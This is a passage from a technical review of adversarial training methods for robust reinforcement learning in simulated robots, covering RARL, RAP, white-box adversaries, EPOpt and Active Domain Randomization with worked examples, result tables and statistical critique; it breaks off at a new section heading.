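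When tested without an adversary, the agents kept a high return over a wider range of masses and frictions than agents trained with plain SAC on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant. For Ant, the masses went up to about sixteen times the standard. The linear adversaries also gave more consistent improvements than random noise across tasks and shifts, which is the best evidence among these studies that the adversary itself helps. There was no benefit on HalfCheetah or Humanoid.

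The failures on those two robots depend on the adversary's strength. Stanton and colleagues suggest choosing the largest shift that doesn't noticeably reduce the return in the unchanged simulator, which a designer can check during training. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, this rule produces agents much like those trained with plain SAC, and no more robust. Again, the paper reports the results under changed physics only as plots, and it doesn't test an agent trained with domain randomisation.

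They also tried disturbances computed from the critic's gradient, which did worse than the linear adversaries. They suspect that the gradient often leads to states where the critic's estimate is wrong rather than to states that would really harm the agent. The same problem may affect other methods that rely on a critic to find the worst case.

### How the training goes wrong

An agent can't learn against an adversary that is too strong. In one experiment in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the agent drove a car up a ramp and had to merge onto a highway, while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. After about 20 rounds, the adversary had learned to block the lane before the agent arrived. For the rest of training, every attempt ended at the end of the ramp, and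 the agent's return stayed at the lowest possible value.

The outcome can also depend on the agent's initial policy. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied systems with linear dynamics and penalties that grow with the square of the error. Huang and colleagues report that alternating updates can be highly unstable even in this simple setting.

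A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let x be a machine's distance from where it should be. The agent pushes it back with force u = −kx and the adversary pushes it away with force w = lx, so that

next x = x + u + w = (1 − k + l)x

At each step, the agent's cost is x² + u² − 5w², and the adversary receives the same amount as a reward. The last term penalizes the adversary for using force, as in the H-infinity game.

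Without an adversary, k = 0.4 and k = 0.6 both work, because each step leaves only 60% of the error in the first case and 40% in the second. If an adversary pushes exactly as hard as the agent, with l = k, the machine stays where it is, and at x = 1 the adversary's reward is 1 − 4k² per step. Against k = 0.6 that reward is −0.44, so the adversary does badly by holding the machine still permanently, and its best choice is l of about 0.23. If the two players keep switching to their best replies from there, they settle at the equilibrium, with k near 0.72 and l near 0.14.

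Against an agent with k = 0.4, the standoff earns the adversary 0.36 at every step until the episode ends. The adversary's reward has no upper limit, and if it pushes slightly harder, neither does the error. The agent's first policy worked well without an adversary, but an adversary trained to completion against it makes the error grow without limit before the agent can respond. RARL caps the adversary's force, but an agent with a weak first policy can still lose every episode.

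Training can also cycle instead of converging. Suppose one number θ describes the agent, one number ω describes the adversary, and the return is θω. The equilibrium is θ = ω = 0. The agent raises θ whenever ω is positive, and the adversary lowers ω whenever θ is positive. If they take turns making small updates, (θ, ω) circles the equilibrium forever.

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, describe yet another failure, in which training stops at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Take the return

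θ²ω² − θω

The equilibrium is again at zero. But if θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, the return is −0.25 and neither player moves. The adversary can't lower the return any further. The agent could raise it to 0 by moving θ to 0 or 2, but the return is at a local minimum with respect to θ, where the slope is zero, so a method that follows the slope leaves θ unchanged.

Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that training with very small steps always ends in such a trap if θω starts above 0.5. They argue that a large network may have many such directions, and that training succeeds only if it starts on the right side in all of them. If the chance of starting on the right side were 50% in each of ten directions, about one run in a thousand would succeed.

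### Action-robust learning with noisy updates

As a way out of such traps, Kamalaruban and colleagues add random noise to every update:

θ ← θ + η · gradient + √(2η) · ε · ξ

Here η is the step size, ξ is a fresh random number for each weight, and ε sets the amount of noise, which shrinks during training. Physicists use the same equation, named after Paul Langevin, to describe a particle that moves downhill while molecules jostle it. The noise can push the agent off the valley floor, and the slope then carries it away. In theory, the method looks for a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy, so it can also handle games whose equilibrium requires randomising.

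They tested it on the action-robust game of Tessler and colleagues, in which the robot carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αā of the agent's action and the adversary's. They used α = 0.1, the value Tessler and colleagues recommend. For the cart, this covers a fairly narrow range of weights. If the agent pushes at full force, the motor delivers between 0.8 and 1 times that force, as if the cart weighed 1 to 1.25 times as much. Imitating a lighter cart would take more than full force, which the mixture can't produce. At half force the range is wider, from 0.91 to 1.43 times the cart's weight.

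According to Kamalaruban and colleagues, Tessler and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient steps on a deterministic policy are suboptimal for the action-robust game, but used them in their experiments because they had no better algorithm. Their agents failed on InvertedPendulum.

Kamalaruban and colleagues trained five agents on each of eight robots, for half a million steps each, and tested them without an adversary at masses and frictions not used in training. Agents trained with the noisy updates were more robust than those trained with two gradient methods on the same game, and they solved InvertedPendulum. The comparison slightly favoured the new method, because the researchers chose the best exploration settings for each robot and method from 24 combinations for the noisy updates but only six for each gradient method.

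The most informative comparison removed the adversary by setting α to zero but kept the noise in the updates. The agents were about as robust as before, and they matched or beat agents trained against an adversary with ordinary gradient steps. Much of the robustness under changed physics may therefore have come from the noise. One plausible reason is that a policy that keeps working while its weights jitter can't depend on very precise movements. The paper presents these results, too, as plots.

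### Keeping the task solvable

Huang and colleagues change the adversary's reward so that making the task impossible no longer pays. They train a third learner, the oracle, in whatever environment the adversary has created, to estimate the best attainable return there. With β for a weight between 0 and 1, the adversary maximises

(1 − β) · (oracle's return) − β · (agent's return)

At β = 1, the adversary creates the usual worst case. At β = 0, it ignores the agent and makes the environment as easy as possible. At β = 0.5, it maximises the agent's regret.

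If the walker's surfaces include wet ice, a worst-case adversary leads it to stand still for a return of 10. An adversary that maximises regret would respond to standing still with normal ground, where the walker earns 90 points less than it could. It would choose slippery ground for the fast gait, for a shortfall of 40 points, and normal ground for the careful gait, for a shortfall of 20. Against this adversary, the walker therefore does best with the careful gait.

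Huang and colleagues also make the agent take account of the adversary's reply. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. This matches how people use robots, since they choose the policy first and only then find out about the environment. An ordinary gradient step assumes that the adversary stays as it is. With θ and ψ for the weights of agent and adversary, and f for the agent's return, the new step follows

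df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ) · (∂f/∂ψ)

The last part estimates how the adversary's best reply will shift and how that shift will affect the return. This estimate requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Networks as small as those in RARL have more than 5,000 weights, so the matrix would have about 30 million entries.

In the highway task, the researchers then removed the adversary and fixed the other car's aggressiveness at various levels from 0 to 10. The new method, with β = 0.5, received far more reward than both ordinary training and worst-case training, and its results varied less across five runs. They also tested LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently. The adversary delayed each engine command by up to ten steps during training, and the tests used constant delays. The new method did best, especially at delays of up to three steps, but no method worked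 well at delays of more than four. Agents trained with β at 0.4 or 0.5 were the most robust, and those at 0.6 or above were too cautious.

Both tests suggest that robustness learned against an adaptive opponent partly transfers to a constant change. Delays are a useful case because an adversary limited to small forces can't imitate them. However, each adversary controlled the same quantity that the researchers later changed. A designer who knew which quantity would change could also have used domain randomisation, which the researchers didn't test.

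### Weaker adversaries first

Another remedy is to begin with a weak adversary and strengthen it gradually. In the method QARL, which Reddi, Tölle and colleagues proposed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2024), the adversary's force limit stays the same but its choices are poor at first. It picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(harm to the agent / τ)

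where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Suppose one push would cost the agent 60 and another 40. At τ = 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55% of the time. At τ = 20 it does so 73% of the time, and at τ = 5 98% of the time. QARL lowers the temperature during training, so the agent can learn to walk before it meets a competent opponent.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* presents RACER, which makes two changes to QARL. A plot of 50,000 states from the training of a walking robot under RARL showed many with a low torso, poor posture and almost no forward speed, so the agent was spending much of its training falling. RACER therefore reduces the adversary's reward whenever the robot is in a risky state, such as when its torso sinks below a set height, so the adversary gains less by knocking the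 robot over. In a test on the walking robot, this gave much higher returns than a version that encouraged attacks in risky states. However, the agent also gets less practice at recovering from near-falls, which a slippery floor could cause.

The other change concerns SAC's critic, which consists of two networks. SAC uses the lower of their two estimates to guard against optimism. An adversary makes the estimates diverge, so the lower one becomes too pessimistic. RACER adds a penalty for disagreement,

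λ(q₀ − q₁)² / 4S

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average size and λ is 0.0001. The penalty is tiny. If the estimates are 100 and 60 and the true value is 80, it adds 0.0005 to a training error of 800.

The researchers trained five agents per method on each of four tasks. The table gives average returns, with the standard deviation across runs. For the first three columns of results, they froze each agent and trained an adversary against it. The last two columns give averages over altered physical properties, such as mass, friction and joint damping, without an adversary.

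| Task | RARL, adversary | QARL, adversary | RACER, adversary | QARL, changed physics | With critic penalty, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 | 214 ± 48 | 264 ± 46 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 | 93 ± 131 | 132 ± 144 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 | 233 ± 35 | 241 ± 21 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 | 295 ± 28 | 301 ± 36 |

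RACER has the highest average return against an adversary on every task, but with five runs and spreads this large, most of the differences could be chance. QARL's curriculum didn't clearly help either, since plain RARL scored slightly higher on two of the tasks. The researchers report plain SAC's return only without an adversary. They could have trained an adversary against a frozen SAC agent, and without that test it is unclear how much adversarial training protected the other agents.

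Under changed physics, RACER also outperformed plain SAC, RARL and QARL on all four tasks, but the full comparison appears only in plots and leaves out domain randomisation. The exact figures come from a test of the critic penalty. With λ at 0.0001 or 0.01, agents did better than QARL on every task, but with λ at 0.001 they did worse on every task. A real effect would probably not reverse at an intermediate value, so chance may explain much of the improvement.

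An agent can do well against an adversary but much worse under changed physics. On Cartpole-Balance, where the highest possible return is 500, QARL's agents scored 498 against an adversary but averaged 295 under altered physics. The researchers had limited the adversary's force to 0.005 on this task, compared with 1 on the others, so that it wouldn't make balancing impossible. The adversary could hardly disturb the pole, so an agent that withstood it had learned little about balancing a heavier one. Some of the altered settings may also have been too hard for any agent.

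## Experiments with several adversaries, and a claim that was revised

Vinitsky and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to beat a single adversary and little else, so they train it against several at once. They call the method RAP, for robustness via adversary populations.

### The wind example

Their argument starts with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always does the same thing in the same state, the wind is predictable, and the robot learns to push back by the right amount. Once the adversary is gone, the robot keeps pushing against a wind that isn't there and may fall over.

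Random gusts don't fix this. The adversary's network usually outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the program draws a new force from that curve at every step. The agent can cancel the force at the centre if the curve is narrow, and the gusts mostly cancel each other if it is wide. Over 100 steps, random gusts of strength 1 typically add up to a net push of about 10, while a steady wind of strength 1 adds up to 100. The agent therefore never practises against a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction. To produce one, the adversary would have to pick a direction at random at the start of each episode and keep to it, which amounts to choosing at random between two policies.

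A small example shows how a second adversary helps. Let w be the wind, from −1 (full strength from the south) to 1 (full strength from the north), and let c be the agent's correction. The agent's penalty is (w + c)². If the wind is always w = 1 in training, the agent learns c = −1 and its penalty is 0. If the wind then stops, the penalty rises to 1, and if it reverses to w = −1, the penalty rises to 4. Suppose instead that one adversary sets w = 1 in half the training episodes and another sets w = −1 in the other half. The average penalty is then 1 + c², so the agent does best with c = 0.

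The two adversaries also stay on opposite sides, but only if they start there. Each follows the slope of the cost, and as long as c lies between −1 and 1, each can gain only by blowing harder from its own side, north or south. If the starting sides are random, three adversaries all start on the same side in a quarter of training runs, and five do so in one run out of sixteen. If two of three blow from the north, the agent settles at c = −1/3.

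The example explains why several adversaries might be better than one. But an agent trained without any wind also learns c = 0. Training with adversaries therefore improves on ordinary training only if the agent learns something more general from them, such as a steadier gait.

### How RAP trains the agent

Vinitsky and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of the TRPO method used in RARL. Training goes as follows:

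1. The program gives the agent and each of the n adversaries a network with random weights.
2. At the start of every episode, it picks one adversary at random, with equal probability. That adversary disturbs the agent's motor commands until the episode ends.
3. After 100,000 simulation steps, the program updates the agent with the records of all the episodes. It updates each adversary only with the episodes in which that adversary took part, using the rewards with the sign reversed.
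4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for 700 rounds.

Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random initial weights and noise in the updates to make the adversaries differ, since nothing in the method forces them to. They expect that if the agent has only one weakness, all the adversaries will find it and end up identical.

The agent maximises its average return over the adversaries, so RAP resembles domain randomisation with learned disturbances in place of the designer's ranges. Both have the drawback that a good average can hide a poor result in one case. An agent that scores 100 against four adversaries and 0 against the fifth averages 80, the same as one that scores 80 against all five.

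Adding adversaries also gives each one less practice. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a round contains at least 100 of them. If every episode runs its full length, a single adversary learns from 100 episodes per round, each of five from about 20, and each of eleven from about nine. The researchers trained ten Hopper agents for each number of adversaries, up to eleven, where their machines ran out of memory. The return in altered environments rose up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They suspect that the agent learns to exploit undertrained adversaries, but did not test this explanation.

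### Swapping the adversaries

If training had reached an equilibrium, the agent would hold up against any permitted adversary, including adversaries from other training runs. Vinitsky and colleagues tested this using runs that differed only in their random seed. They tested each agent against the adversaries from all the other runs, with 20 episodes per pairing.

Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against all the others, while agents trained against three did about as well against adversaries they hadn't trained with as against those three.

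The researchers point out that the second group might have met weaker adversaries, since the swapped-in adversaries also came from runs with three adversaries. Testing both groups of agents against the same new adversaries would have settled this. The researchers instead rely on tests under changed physics, with no adversary.

### Returns under changed physics

For each robot, the table shows average returns on the eight harder tests, which mix high-friction and low-friction surfaces. The researchers held these tests back until training and tuning were complete. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

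| Robot | No adversary | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1636 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 3656 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3613 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 |

On Hopper, training against three adversaries instead of one raised the return by 75%. On HalfCheetah, the gain was 7% with three and 13% with five, and on Ant there was almost no gain. RAP performed about as well as domain randomisation on Hopper, about 10% worse on Ant and far better on HalfCheetah.

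A single adversary was less reliable. On the ordinary grid of masses and frictions, Hopper scored slightly lower with one adversary than with none (1094 against 1182), although Pinto and colleagues had found a benefit for the same robot. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL may have worked better because its designers chose the points on the body where the adversary pushed, whereas their own adversary acted through the motors.

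RAP and domain randomisation had nearly equal average returns on Hopper because RAP was well ahead in five of the eight tests and far behind in the other three. The averages below are calculated from the returns the paper lists for each test.

| Hopper | No adversary | Domain randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five tests | 420 | 1608 | 1166 | 2192 | 2148 |
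| Average of the other three | 557 | 1683 | 497 | 603 | 590 |

The agent trained against three adversaries earned five times as much as an ordinary agent in the first group of tests and only 8% more in the second. The agent trained against one adversary did slightly worse than an ordinary agent in the second group. The randomised agent earned about the same in both.

The foot's friction may explain why RAP passed some tests and failed others. The paper lists three of the eight tests as having high foot friction, and RAP failed two of those and one other. The results for the last two tests appear in reverse order in the paper. If their labels were accidentally swapped, the three failures would be exactly the three tests with high foot friction, and RAP would have prepared Hopper for a slippery foot but not for a sticky one. Whatever the cause, training against the adversaries prepared Hopper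 for only some of the changes in friction, which is expected because their disturbances can imitate only some physical errors.

On Ant, the randomised agent had the highest return in all eight tests. Four of the tests were so hard that no method averaged more than 1,400 in any of them, compared with over 5,200 in the other four. In the hard tests, agents trained against one adversary did slightly better on average than those trained against three or five, but the difference was much smaller than the spread between runs.

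### Why domain randomisation failed on HalfCheetah

On HalfCheetah, the randomised agent did much worse than an agent trained in a single environment. Vinitsky and colleagues examined the randomised agent's returns at each combination of mass and friction and found that it was much better at low friction and considerably worse elsewhere. They blame the averaging objective, which allows such a trade-off, as in the example of the two gaits.

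This can't be the whole explanation, because the randomised agent's average was poor as well. It earned 3864 on the ranges it trained on, while the ordinary agent earned 5659 on the same grid and the agent with five adversaries earned 6323. The randomised agent was trained only to do well on average over those ranges, so its training failed to find policies that were much better by that measure. In a short workshop version of the paper, Vinitsky and colleagues also suspect additional difficulties with the optimisation.

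The range of frictions seems to have caused the difficulty. With friction scaled by 0.1 to 0.9, the agent never trained at the standard value of 1 and sometimes had only a tenth of the usual friction. When the researchers used a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation produced the most robust agent. They report this comparison only as plots.

The same low range worked well for Ant, so a designer can't tell a good range from a bad one from the numbers alone. But the failure on HalfCheetah would have been easy to detect, because an ordinary agent would have outscored the randomised one on the randomised settings. Vinitsky and colleagues mention another remedy from earlier work, training only on the worst few per cent of settings. That would discourage the agent from doing badly in some settings to do better in others, but it wouldn't necessarily help an agent that can't find a good policy.

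### Was the comparison fair?

The randomised agent had the advantage of training on the test grid's ranges, but the adversarial agents also had some access to the grid. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the researchers tried two learning rates and three values of another training setting, and kept the settings that gave the highest average return on the grid of altered masses and frictions. They then trained ten new agents with those settings.

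They had a good reason to tune this way. An agent's return against an adversary depends on how strong both of them are, so it may not show how robust the agent is. But a designer who doesn't know how the real environment will differ can't build such a grid. The claim that RAP needs no knowledge of the coming changes therefore holds for its training but not for its tuning in this study.

The randomised agent still had the larger advantage because it trained on the altered settings for 70 million steps, while the adversarial agents benefited only from a choice among a few configurations. This makes RAP's score of 1598 on Hopper more impressive. On the ordinary grid, where the randomised agent's advantage was greatest, it scored 2662 to RAP's 2039.

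The eight harder tests don't fully remove either side's advantage, because they use the same highest and lowest frictions in new combinations. They also change only friction. For a cleaner comparison, researchers would have to tune every method on one kind of change, such as friction, and test it on another, such as motor delays.

The designer of a RAP setup also has to choose how many adversaries to use, how strong they are and where they act. In the results above, five adversaries were best on HalfCheetah and three on the other two robots. Vinitsky and colleagues count the better result for each robot, which slightly favours RAP, though with either three or five adversaries RAP beats domain randomisation on HalfCheetah and loses to it on Ant.

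"Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations" does not claim to know why several adversaries help. RAP may come closer to an equilibrium in which the adversary randomises between policies, or it may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. To help decide between these explanations, the paper suggests giving a single adversary a random number as an extra input, so that it can play several policies, and checking whether the advantage of a population disappears.

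### The worst three of ten

RAP gives every adversary the same weight, even one the agent now handles well. Training against only the most damaging adversary can make the agent too cautious. As a compromise, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train the agent to maximise its average return against the k most damaging of m adversaries. They used k = 3 and m = 10 in their experiments. RAP is the special case in which k equals m.

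Suppose a walker must choose among three gaits. The bold gait earns 5, 45 and 50 against the three most damaging of ten adversaries and 100 against each of the others. The steady gait earns 10, 60 and 70 against its three worst and 90 against each of the others. The timid gait earns 20 against one adversary and 50 against each of the other nine.

| Gait | Average over all ten | Average over the worst three | Worst one |
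|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80 | 33 | 5 |
| Steady | 77 | 47 | 10 |
| Timid | 47 | 40 | 20 |

RAP would choose the bold gait and strict worst-case training the timid one. Averaging over the worst three leads to the steady gait.

In each round, the program estimates the agent's return against each of the ten adversaries and updates only the three that do the most damage. It then re-estimates the returns and updates the agent against the three that now do the most damage.

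Dong and colleagues also present two theorems about how many adversaries it takes to approximate the worst one. The first concerns a fixed set of adversaries, varied enough that every possible adversary is within ε of some member, measured by the agent's return. The worst member of the set is then at most ε less damaging than the worst possible adversary. They conclude that about 1/ε adversaries are enough, but the theorem only gives a lower bound of about 1/ε on the size of such a set, so the set could be far larger.

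The second theorem concerns adversaries drawn at random. If each draw has probability q of landing close enough to the worst adversary, the number needed to succeed with probability 1 − δ is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − q)

With q = 5%, a 95% chance of success requires 59 adversaries, and ten would succeed only 40% of the time. For adversaries with thousands of weights, q is probably much smaller than 5%. Neither theorem covers the actual method, in which the adversaries learn. For learning adversaries, Dong and colleagues prove that if the agent faces only the worst of them, a group has the same optimal solution as a single adversary. Any benefit from using a group must then come from easier training.

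They tested the method on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, with ten runs each and an adversary that pushes on the body as in RARL. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, their agents kept a higher return across grids of altered mass and friction than agents trained with RARL, RAP or ordinary training. The advantage was less clear on Walker2D. They report these results as plots. They didn't include domain randomisation, so we can't tell from this study whether herding would beat it.

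The exact figures concern other disturbances, such as a new adversary trained against the frozen agent. They show how much the ranking of the methods depends on the training algorithm. These are the normalised returns on Hopper against the new adversary:

| Training algorithm | No adversary | One adversary | All ten (RAP) | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
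| PPO | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With TRPO, the methods ranked as Dong and colleagues predicted. With PPO, training against one adversary worked as well as their method and much better than RAP. Under random noise in the actions, RAP's agent with PPO did worse than the ordinary agent (0.53 against 0.72). This appears to contradict Vinitsky and colleagues, who also used PPO and found RAP much better than one adversary on Hopper. But Dong and colleagues used ten adversaries, well past the number at which the results of Vinitsky and colleagues began to decline. Dong and colleagues also used a batch size of 4,000, compared with 100,000 for Vinitsky and colleagues, so each adversary may have had very little data to learn from.

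### Adversaries that see inside the agent

Researchers can strengthen the opposition by adding adversaries or by giving them better information. The cart's adversary had to guess the agent's force to imitate a wrong mass. A white-box adversary also observes the agent's intended actions or the activations inside its network.

*White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, 2022) tested whether this helps. An ordinary adversary could in principle learn to predict the same information, because the agent's network computes it from the state. But the agent keeps changing during training, so the prediction would always lag behind.

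The information improved the attacks. In a simulated football game, with adversaries trained against 20 frozen agents, the best white-box adversaries did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million. An adversary that is better at beating a frozen agent isn't necessarily better to train against, so a second experiment tested robustness.

The researchers trained HalfCheetah and Hopper agents with SAC for two million steps. One group had no adversary. Another trained against three ordinary adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode, as in RAP. The last group trained against three white-box adversaries, which received the agent's action output and the activations of its last hidden layer. For each group and robot, the researchers trained 40 agents and kept the 20 with the best final performance.

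They then removed the adversaries and tested the agents on 64 combinations of mass and friction, all of them different from the standard values. For HalfCheetah, the mass ranged from 0.2 to 3 times the standard and friction from 0.05 to 1.9 times. Hopper's mass went up to only 1.2 times the standard. The workshop version, which Casper and colleagues presented in February 2023, gives these average returns:

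| Robot | No adversary | Ordinary adversaries | White-box adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 902 | 914 | 1019 |
| Hopper | 673 | 645 | 716 |

Agents trained against white-box adversaries had the highest average on both robots. They beat agents trained without an adversary by 13% on HalfCheetah and 6% on Hopper, and agents trained against ordinary adversaries by 11% on both. Ordinary adversaries made almost no difference on HalfCheetah and slightly lowered the average on Hopper.

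The researchers used one-sided t-tests to check whether chance could explain the lead. The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large in the predicted direction if there were no real difference.

| White-box adversaries compared with | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.085 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary adversaries | 0.111 | 0.009 |

Only one of the four comparisons is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. In the abstract, Casper and colleagues nevertheless claim that white-box adversaries can make agents more robust to domain shifts. In the first version, from September 2022, they wrote that the p-values suggest greater robustness is "likely". They dropped that word in the workshop version, which made the claim firmer, although the numbers were the same. They also added in the discussion that the improvements in this experiment "were only modest".

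### The revised result

In October 2023, Casper, Killian and colleagues revised the paper as *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* and withdrew the claim that white-box adversaries are better training partners than ordinary ones. For the new experiment, they replaced SAC with PPO and used only HalfCheetah. They trained 50 agents of each type for 2.5 million steps and kept the best 25. On the grid of altered masses and frictions, they saw no sign of a difference between agents trained against white-box and ordinary adversaries.

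Both groups were more robust than agents trained without an adversary. For white-box adversaries, the one-sided p-value was 0.036. Casper and colleagues count the result for ordinary adversaries as a replication of RARL and RAP, though they don't give a p-value. They drew one of three adversaries for each episode, so the result mainly supports RAP.

The revision changed the training algorithm, the length of training and the number of agents, so it isn't an exact repeat. It also left out Hopper, where the only significant result had appeared. White-box adversaries may still help agents trained with SAC, or agents on Hopper. But the benefit disappeared when the revision used another common algorithm, so the evidence for a general claim is weak.

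The training algorithm may also explain why ordinary adversaries helped HalfCheetah in the revision but not before. SAC's entropy bonus can make an agent more robust, which leaves less for an adversary to improve. Stanton and colleagues likewise found no benefit for HalfCheetah with SAC, while Vinitsky and colleagues found one with PPO. Hopper fits this pattern less well, because Stanton and colleagues did find an improvement there with SAC.

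### Selected runs, one-sided tests and small effects

Both versions of the white-box study discard the worse half of their agents. This is defensible because some training runs fail completely, and a designer would also train several agents and use a good one. But the selection favours methods whose results vary more. The upper half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods both average a reward of 900, with standard deviations of 100 and 300, their better halves average 980 and 1140. The second method appears far better, although a typical agent from either earns the same reward.

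That calculation assumes researchers select agents by the same score they report. Casper and colleagues selected agents by final performance in training but reported returns under changed physics, so the effect would be smaller. It would still work in the same direction if agents that do well in training also tend to do well under changed physics.

Selecting the best half of the agents also makes p-values too small. The remaining agents differ less than the full group did, so the average looks more precise than it is. In the extreme case, where both scores rank the agents identically, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gives a false alarm about 11% of the time. The p-value of 0.009 in the workshop paper would then correspond to about 0.04, and the 0.036 in the revision to about 0.09. The correct p-values probably lie between these and the published ones. Reporting the results for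 all the agents next to those for the best half would have avoided the problem.

A one-sided test counts only differences in the direction that the researchers predicted. It is appropriate if they would treat a large difference in the other direction as no effect. But adversarial training can make an agent worse, as it did in some of Vinitsky and colleagues' tests, and most readers would want to know about that. A two-sided test doubles the p-values, to 0.17 and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, 0.19 and 0.018 for Hopper, and 0.072 for the revision. Only the comparison with ordinary adversaries on Hopper remains below 0.05, and it is still above 0.0125, the threshold under a standard correction for four tests. That result is also partly due to a weak baseline, because ordinary adversaries had done worse on Hopper than no adversary.

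However, all four differences in the workshop paper favoured white-box adversaries. Combining the two robots' one-sided p-values with Fisher's method gives 0.047 for the comparison with no adversary and 0.008 for the comparison with ordinary adversaries. These combined values have the same problems of selection and one-sided testing as the original p-values, but they are good enough to justify a larger experiment.

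The experiment was too small to settle the matter. On HalfCheetah, white-box training beat ordinary training by 117 points, and the p-value of 0.085 implies a standard deviation of roughly 260 between agents. If the true difference were 117, a study with 20 agents per group would find a significant difference in a two-sided test only about 30% of the time. The measured difference would have to be about 170 to be significant, so any study that found a significant benefit would overstate it by at least about 45%. Detecting a true difference of 117 points 80% of the time would take about 80 agents per group, with none discarded.

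## Adversaries that choose the environment's settings

An adversary that pushes on a robot can simulate a heavier torso or a slicker floor only if some permitted force has the same effect. Other methods avoid this problem by changing the torso or the floor directly. As in domain randomisation, the designer chooses which settings may vary and gives a range for each. But an adversary or a weighting rule, rather than chance, determines which values the agent trains on most.

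### Training on the worst tenth

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, still draw the settings at random, but they train the agent only on the episodes that went worst. The objective is the conditional value at risk, the same softer aim that Pinto and colleagues later adopted for RARL. Choose a fraction ε, and let y be the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of the draws. The objective is then

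maximise over π: the average of J(π, P(ξ)), over draws of ξ for which J(π, P(ξ)) ≤ y

With ε = 1 this is ordinary domain randomisation, and as ε shrinks it approaches optimising for the worst case. If one episode in ten is on slippery ground, domain randomisation chooses the fast gait for the walker with two gaits, because it averages 92 and the careful gait averages 78. With ε = 0.1, only the slippery episodes count, and the careful gait scores 60 to the fast gait's 20. The careful gait stays ahead until ε reaches 0.3.

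In each round, EPOpt draws 240 combinations of settings and runs one episode with each. With ε = 0.1, it then updates the agent on the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. Training only on the worst episodes from the start was unstable, because the agent needs some good episodes to discover what works. The researchers therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100.

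They varied Hopper's torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Mass, for example, followed a bell curve around 6, cut off at 3 and 9. They then tested the finished agents on a grid of settings:

| Episodes used in training | Average return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, no variation | 1710 | 414 | 1323 |
| All (domain randomisation) | 3224 | 1354 | 3461 |
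| Worst half | 3122 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Worst fifth | 3097 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Worst tenth | 3063 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Worst twentieth | 2889 | 2633 | 2939 |

Plain randomisation accounted for nearly all the improvement in the average. Training on the worst tenth lowered the average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is a good trade for most robots. Some settings were still difficult. At the 5th percentile, the return rose only from 1198 to 1618. Training on the worst half didn't help at all.

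### Looking for settings that change the agent's behaviour

EPOpt discards many of the episodes it simulates. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead train a sampler to propose useful settings. They had noticed that agents learn more from some settings than from others. In LunarLander, the main engine's standard strength is 13, and a weaker engine makes landing harder. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range from 8 to 20 than agents trained on all of it.

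A designer usually doesn't know in advance which settings are useful. The program searches for them with a sampler, which proposes settings for an altered environment. It runs the agent in both this environment and the standard one, and a network called the discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of episode apart. The sampler's reward increases with the discriminator's confidence that an altered episode is altered, which pushes the sampler towards settings where the agent behaves unusually. The sampler consists of ten to fifteen small policies, and a term in their updates pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same settings. It is not strictly an adversary, because its reward doesn't depend on the agent's return.

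In LunarLander, the sampler sampled all engine strengths about equally often for the first 650,000 steps. It then concentrated on strong engines until the agent could handle them, and finally moved to weak ones. Agents trained this way landed well with weak engines, where agents trained with uniform randomisation failed.

The researchers also tested settings outside the training range. A simulated arm learned to push a puck with friction and damping 0.67 to 1 times the standard values, then had to push one at 0.5 to 0.67 times, which slides further. Agents trained with the sampler got the puck closer to its target than agents trained on uniformly sampled settings in all but one part of the test range. A reaching arm with eight varied settings also did better with the sampler when its joints were unusually weak. The paper reports these results as plots and does not compare the sampler with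 an adversary that lowers the agent's return.

### Searching for the single worst setting

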